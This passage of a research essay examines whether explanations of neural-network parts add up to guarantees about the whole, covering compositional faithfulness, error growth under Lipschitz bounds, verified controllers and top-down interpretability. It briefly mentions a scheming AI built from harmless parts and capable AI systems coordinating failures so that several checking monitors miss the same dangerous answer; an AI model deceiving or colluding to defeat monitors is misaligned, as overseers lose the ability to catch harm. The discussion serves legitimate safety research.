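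The same reasoning applies to harmlessness. Transistors don't plan or deceive, so if a scheming AI can run on a computer chip, harmless parts can make up a harmful whole. An inspector who watched each logic gate while the AI ran would see nothing wrong. This is a reason to be wary of plans to split an AI system into many small pieces and check them one by one, for example by hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one circuit each. As the number of pieces grows, more of the difficulty lies in putting the explanations back together.

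The example is sound, but it shows only that understanding can get lost when parts are combined. The same chip can run the leap-year program, and anybody who reads that program can predict its answers. The two cases differ in the levels between the transistor and the behaviour. The leap-year program has an unbroken series of levels, in which transistors make up gates, gates make up a processor, and a compiler turns the rule about centuries into instructions for the processor. The network's series stops at "multiply these matrices by these lists of numbers", and there are no dependable contracts for anything between a single weight and the finished answer.

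Critics of the argument accept that predictable parts don't guarantee a predictable whole, but say people can choose to combine parts well. They cite chip factories, which have billions of components, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. They see the task as closer to engineering than to research, and think the real danger is that equally powerful opaque systems will be much easier to build (premise 4). Other readers doubt these examples, saying that people understand factories and kernels well enough to run them but not well enough to give solid guarantees.

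Whether predictable parts make a predictable whole depends heavily on their interfaces. If the parts affect one another in a few known ways, even a large assembly is unlikely to do something its builders never imagined. Defenders of the argument doubt that ordinary language is a good enough interface, though some optimists about dividing work among many people or AI systems seem to think it is. People seldom disagree about what "tree" means, but clients often fail to tell a seller what they want, and nobody who later works from the message can restore what it left out.

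### Explanations with an error bound

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to state precisely when explanations of parts add up. They draw a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires. The diagram shows only what connects to what, and each box $i$ also has a meaning, which is the function $f_i$ that it computes. An explanation attaches a description in human terms to each box. To test it, someone who has only the descriptions writes down the function $\hat f_i$ that each one implies. The explanation is compositionally faithful, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

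$$d(f_i, \hat f_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every box } i$$

where $d$ is some chosen measure of the difference between two functions. "A mathematical function" is a true description of every box, but it fails the test because nobody could reconstruct anything from it.

Checking that an explanation is right about each part is stricter than checking that it gives the right final output. Suppose one box triples a number and the next doubles it, but the explanation reverses them. The output is six times the input either way. But an engineer who removes the second box will expect twice the input and get three times.

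Existing methods differ in what they have to match. Transcoders have to match each layer separately, so they can't capture a mechanism that extends across several. The larger diagrams that researchers draw from features only have to match the model as a whole, so any claim about one part needs further evidence. If researchers measure $d$ only on ordinary text, the bound holds only for ordinary text. In a short version of the paper about creative systems, Gauderis and colleagues require the explanation to hold beyond familiar examples, because creativity depends on going beyond them.

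Many explanations of a model may pass the test, and Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing the most concise. They add up the bits needed to describe the wiring, describe each box, and translate the boxes into human concepts. Their worked example is a classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Description of the classifier | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
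|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts that share an intermediate step | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| The same, without the link from that step to the colour part | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The last change doesn't affect the output because the colour part didn't use the link. The shortest description is also the most useful here, since an engineer can see from the diagram that changing the animal part won't affect the colours.

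A shorter description can also be harder to read. Gauderis and colleagues therefore accept one only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the length of the translation. That length varies from reader to reader, and they offer no direct way to measure it. They suggest a scoring system based on the hope that people can understand most of a capable system's important behaviour, though their formal results don't assume this.

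They also cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a manageable number of small functions, each with only a few inputs. This does not establish premise 2, because logic gates already provide such a split, and knowing every gate isn't enough to predict the whole. The theorem doesn't ensure that the small functions mean anything to people. The framework is still theoretical, with no experiments on trained networks.

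### How small errors grow

Gauderis and colleagues write that reconstructing each part "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This is true if the descriptions are exact, but if they are only accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the claim needs one more condition, because each part also receives the errors of the parts before it.

Take a chain of $L$ parts. Each description is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and no part magnifies a difference between two inputs by more than a factor $K$, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz bound:

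$$|f_i(x) - f_i(y)| \le K\,|x - y|$$

Write $e_i$ for the gap between the real signal after part $i$ and the signal that someone would forecast from the descriptions. The part magnifies the gap that it receives and adds an error of its own:

$$e_i \le K e_{i-1} + \varepsilon, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

The gap is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ after one part, $\varepsilon(1 + K)$ after two, and after $L$ parts

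$$e_L \le \varepsilon\,(1 + K + \dots + K^{L-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{K^L - 1}{K - 1}$$

For $K = 1$ the sum is $L\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound depends far more on $K$ than on anything else. The last column uses 94 parts, the number of layers in Qwen3-235B.

| Magnification $K$ | 10 parts | 94 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.13 | $7 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
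| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.10 |

Each component's description may be accurate to within $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for signals with a size of about 1. If each component can multiply the error it receives by up to $K = 1.5$, the total error after ten components can be as large as the signal, which makes the forecast useless. At $K = 0.9$, the total error never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-K) = 0.1$, however long the chain.

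A contract for a part therefore has to limit how much the part magnifies input errors as well as how much error it adds. A guarantee that "the output is within 0.01 of this formula" may be enough for a part that works alone, but an engineer can't chain the part with others without knowing $K$. An error-correcting layer of the kind proposed for superposition would help because it shrinks small errors.

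A low $K$ is hard to achieve in a transformer because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so any error already in the stream passes straight through. If that error also changes the layer's output by up to 5% of the error's size, $K$ can be as high as 1.05. To get $K$ below 1, the layer would have to cancel part of the error.

*BlockCert* (2025) presents a theorem of this kind for transformers, in which each block has its own error and its own magnification. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the reasoning. To apply the theorem, the researchers measured the errors on sample text and certified the magnification of selected feedforward layers in a small model, TinyLlama, but only for limited ranges of input. They could not prove that every block of a real transformer has a magnification of at most 1, so they treated the limits on magnification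 as an assumption.

### Limiting magnification by design

Standard attention has no finite $K$ because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. A change of 0.01 in the query shifts the score by 0.1 if the key is 10, but by 10 if the key is 1,000. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews several replacements. One scores the squared distance between query and key instead of their product, but its bound gets worse as the text gets longer. A contract could also limit the size of the activations, which would make $K$ finite, though possibly enormous.

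In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the attention and limited the weight matrices throughout training. This let them combine the bounds of the parts into a bound on how much the whole model can magnify a change in its input. With that bound below 10, a model with 145 million weights reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. The constrained model could match the ordinary one only when the researchers let the bound rise to $10^{264}$.

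A bound of that size is useless in practice, because guaranteeing an output to within 0.01 of its forecast would require knowing the input to within $10^{-266}$. But the model behaved far better than the bound guarantees. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound multiplies the worst-case magnifications of all the parts, but these seldom coincide, because the signals that one part magnifies most are usually not the ones the previous part produces. Tighter bounds can be calculated, but a network's exact magnification is very hard to compute, so the model may well be much steadier than anyone can prove.

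Some smaller networks lose less accuracy when their magnification is kept low. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple image classifiers, both right about 45% of the time. One had a magnification bound of 15.2 and the other 7,619, and the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when they altered the images to mislead it. Some image networks now have a certified radius, which means that changes to the image within that radius provably can't alter the answer. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

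### What people have proved

Proofs are easier for systems in which a whole network counts as one part. Suppose that a network steers a small vehicle along a road that extends 5 metres on either side of its centre line. The vehicle is $x$ metres from the centre, the network moves it to $x + u(x)$, and a gust of wind then pushes it by at most 1 metre. The network has the contract

$$|x| \le 5 \;\Rightarrow\; |x + u(x)| \le 4$$

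If the vehicle starts on the road, it is within 4 metres of the centre after steering and within 5 after the gust, so it is still on the road. The same holds for every later step.

The proof has two parts, which need different tools. A solver for neural networks can check the contract for every $x$ in the range, without anyone having to explain the weights. A proof assistant, a program that checks general mathematical arguments, is used for the part about the road and the wind. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, a language that connects these tools. From one specification, Vehicle can produce a loss for training the network towards the contract, a query for a solver called Marabou, and code for a proof assistant.

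Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because what one part guarantees has to satisfy what the next part assumes. Larger systems have many more places where it can fail. In NeuroSymLand, for example, a perception network's output is converted into statements with probabilities, and the system then applies ordinary logic to them. Engineers also have to translate written requirements into formal ones, and proven properties into monitors that check the system as it runs. A mistake in any of these translations can invalidate the result. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which sets out a research agenda for such systems, still describes combining local guarantees into meaningful assurance for the whole as the central challenge.

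Proofs that rely on the parts inside a network have so far covered only very small networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. A brute-force proof of such a model's accuracy runs it on every possible list. For four numbers between 0 and 63, there are $64^4$, or nearly 17 million, lists, and each further number multiplies the total by 64. A researcher who knows how the model finds the largest number can write a program that skips most of this work and still returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

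A closer match between the explanation and the model raises the guaranteed minimum, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations. The main obstacle was what the 2024 paper calls "compounding structureless errors". Whatever the explanation leaves out has no pattern that the proof could use, so the proof has to allow for the worst case throughout, even if such errors mostly cancel in practice. The 2024 paper suggests that later work might estimate the typical case instead, which would give less protection against rare combinations.

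Proofs about smaller components should take less computation, and Lee and colleagues report that verification scaled better when they applied it to the components of a divided classifier. But a proof about the components doesn't cover inputs on which they and the original network disagree, so an engineer who wants the guarantee would have to use the components instead of the original.

### Components that stay opaque

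Manheim, who proposed the name "deepware", granted that composable networks might solve some of the problem. But he predicted that people still wouldn't understand them well, because each component would itself be deepware.

The steering network is a partial answer because an engineer can rely on its contract without knowing how it works, as with CHAR. But when nobody can write the contract down, as with medical advice, not knowing how the network works is a serious problem.

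Engineers also manage hardware and software that no single person understands, by measuring how often each part fails and arranging for parts to fail independently. Suppose three networks check a chatbot's answers, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. All three will miss the same dangerous answer one time in a million if their misses are independent, but it can happen one time in a hundred if they learned from the same data and have the same blind spot. Each network's failure rate is the same in both cases, so a contract that specifies only accuracy can't distinguish them. Capable AI systems might even coordinate their failures on purpose.

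### Systems without a shortcut

Another objection comes from ecology. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without working through every day in between, but some systems are thought to be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their future state is to run them or simulate every step. Proponents of the objection expect advanced AI in a complicated environment to be one of these systems. Studying its circuits would then rarely produce a forecast sooner than running it would.

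Nobody has shown that trained networks are irreducible in general, and some of their behaviour is clearly reducible. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from a circuit in their model that an unmatched bracket in a comment would cause it to make an error.

Irreducibility can rule out an exact forecast of a system's behaviour and still allow strict bounds on it, which are what Conjecture wanted for its systems. Suppose each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some rules of this kind produce patterns that nobody knows how to predict without computing every step. But under any such rule, and from any starting pattern, changing one cell can affect at most 201 cells after 100 steps, the original and 100 on either side, because the change can spread by only one cell in each direction per step.

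Proponents of coarse models of AI expect them to make reliable but limited predictions, much as a forester can roughly predict the mix of species in a forest but not which tree will fill a gap in the canopy. They suspect that an intention to deceive is too fine-grained for these models to predict. Their opponents reply that AI researchers can record everything that happens inside a network, which no biologist can do with a forest or a brain. This is an advantage, but it doesn't extend to the environment where the network will eventually operate.

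### Explaining from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against trying to explain AI from its smallest parts. They point out that meteorologists don't trace single molecules and psychologists don't add up the contributions of single neurons. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and it seems unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, the model presumably wouldn't have needed to be so large. Compression also tends to drop unusual cases, which is often where the risks are.

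The point about size is weaker against modules than against a single summary. The Linux kernel is also too large to summarise in a paragraph, but a programmer changing one part needs to read only that part and the contracts of its neighbours. A library of contracts for a network could likewise be very long and still usable if each forecast required reading only a few pages. Whether that is possible depends on premise 3.

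The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. An explanation that fits on average can fail in the cases where people need it, as many of Drori's pronoun circuits did. This is a good reason to want contracts with worst-case bounds, but the worst-case bounds for language models came out at $10^{264}$.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but the meaning vanished when they switched to another collection of text. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the parts they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind's researchers deprioritized sparse autoencoders after these did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott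 conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The bracket forecast and Goodfire's decomposition are more recent and are evidence against such a strong verdict, but both concern small models.

They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one for honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. They note that removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour little, and they infer that how the parts are organised matters more than any single part. But the effects of changing larger patterns can also be hard to predict. When Li and colleagues ablated a direction for misalignment in a copy of the model trained on different data, misalignment increased.

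### Contracts in an open environment

A system can also surprise its makers when every part works as specified. Suppose the network steers the vehicle to 4 metres from the centre of the road, the limit its contract allows, and a gust then pushes it another 2 metres, into the ditch. The proof was valid, but it relied on a false assumption about the wind.

The contract at least states its assumption about wind, so engineers could add a monitor that stops the vehicle when a gust gets close to the limit. Contracts also have an advantage over testing when someone is trying to cause a failure. A test covers only the inputs the testers thought of, whereas the steering contract holds for every position on the road, including any an attacker might choose.

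The assumptions for a general-purpose agent are much harder to list. Each outside tool that an agent such as GPT-6.1 Astra uses adds to the environment that a contract would have to describe. An agent also changes its environment as it works. If it sends e-mails, the replies become its next inputs, and a proof about its behaviour would need a contract for the people who write them. Designers can avoid part of this problem by limiting what the agent can do. For example, the office assistant's rule about managers' approval doesn't depend on what the e-mails contain, as long as the agent has no other way to pay and can't forge the approval.
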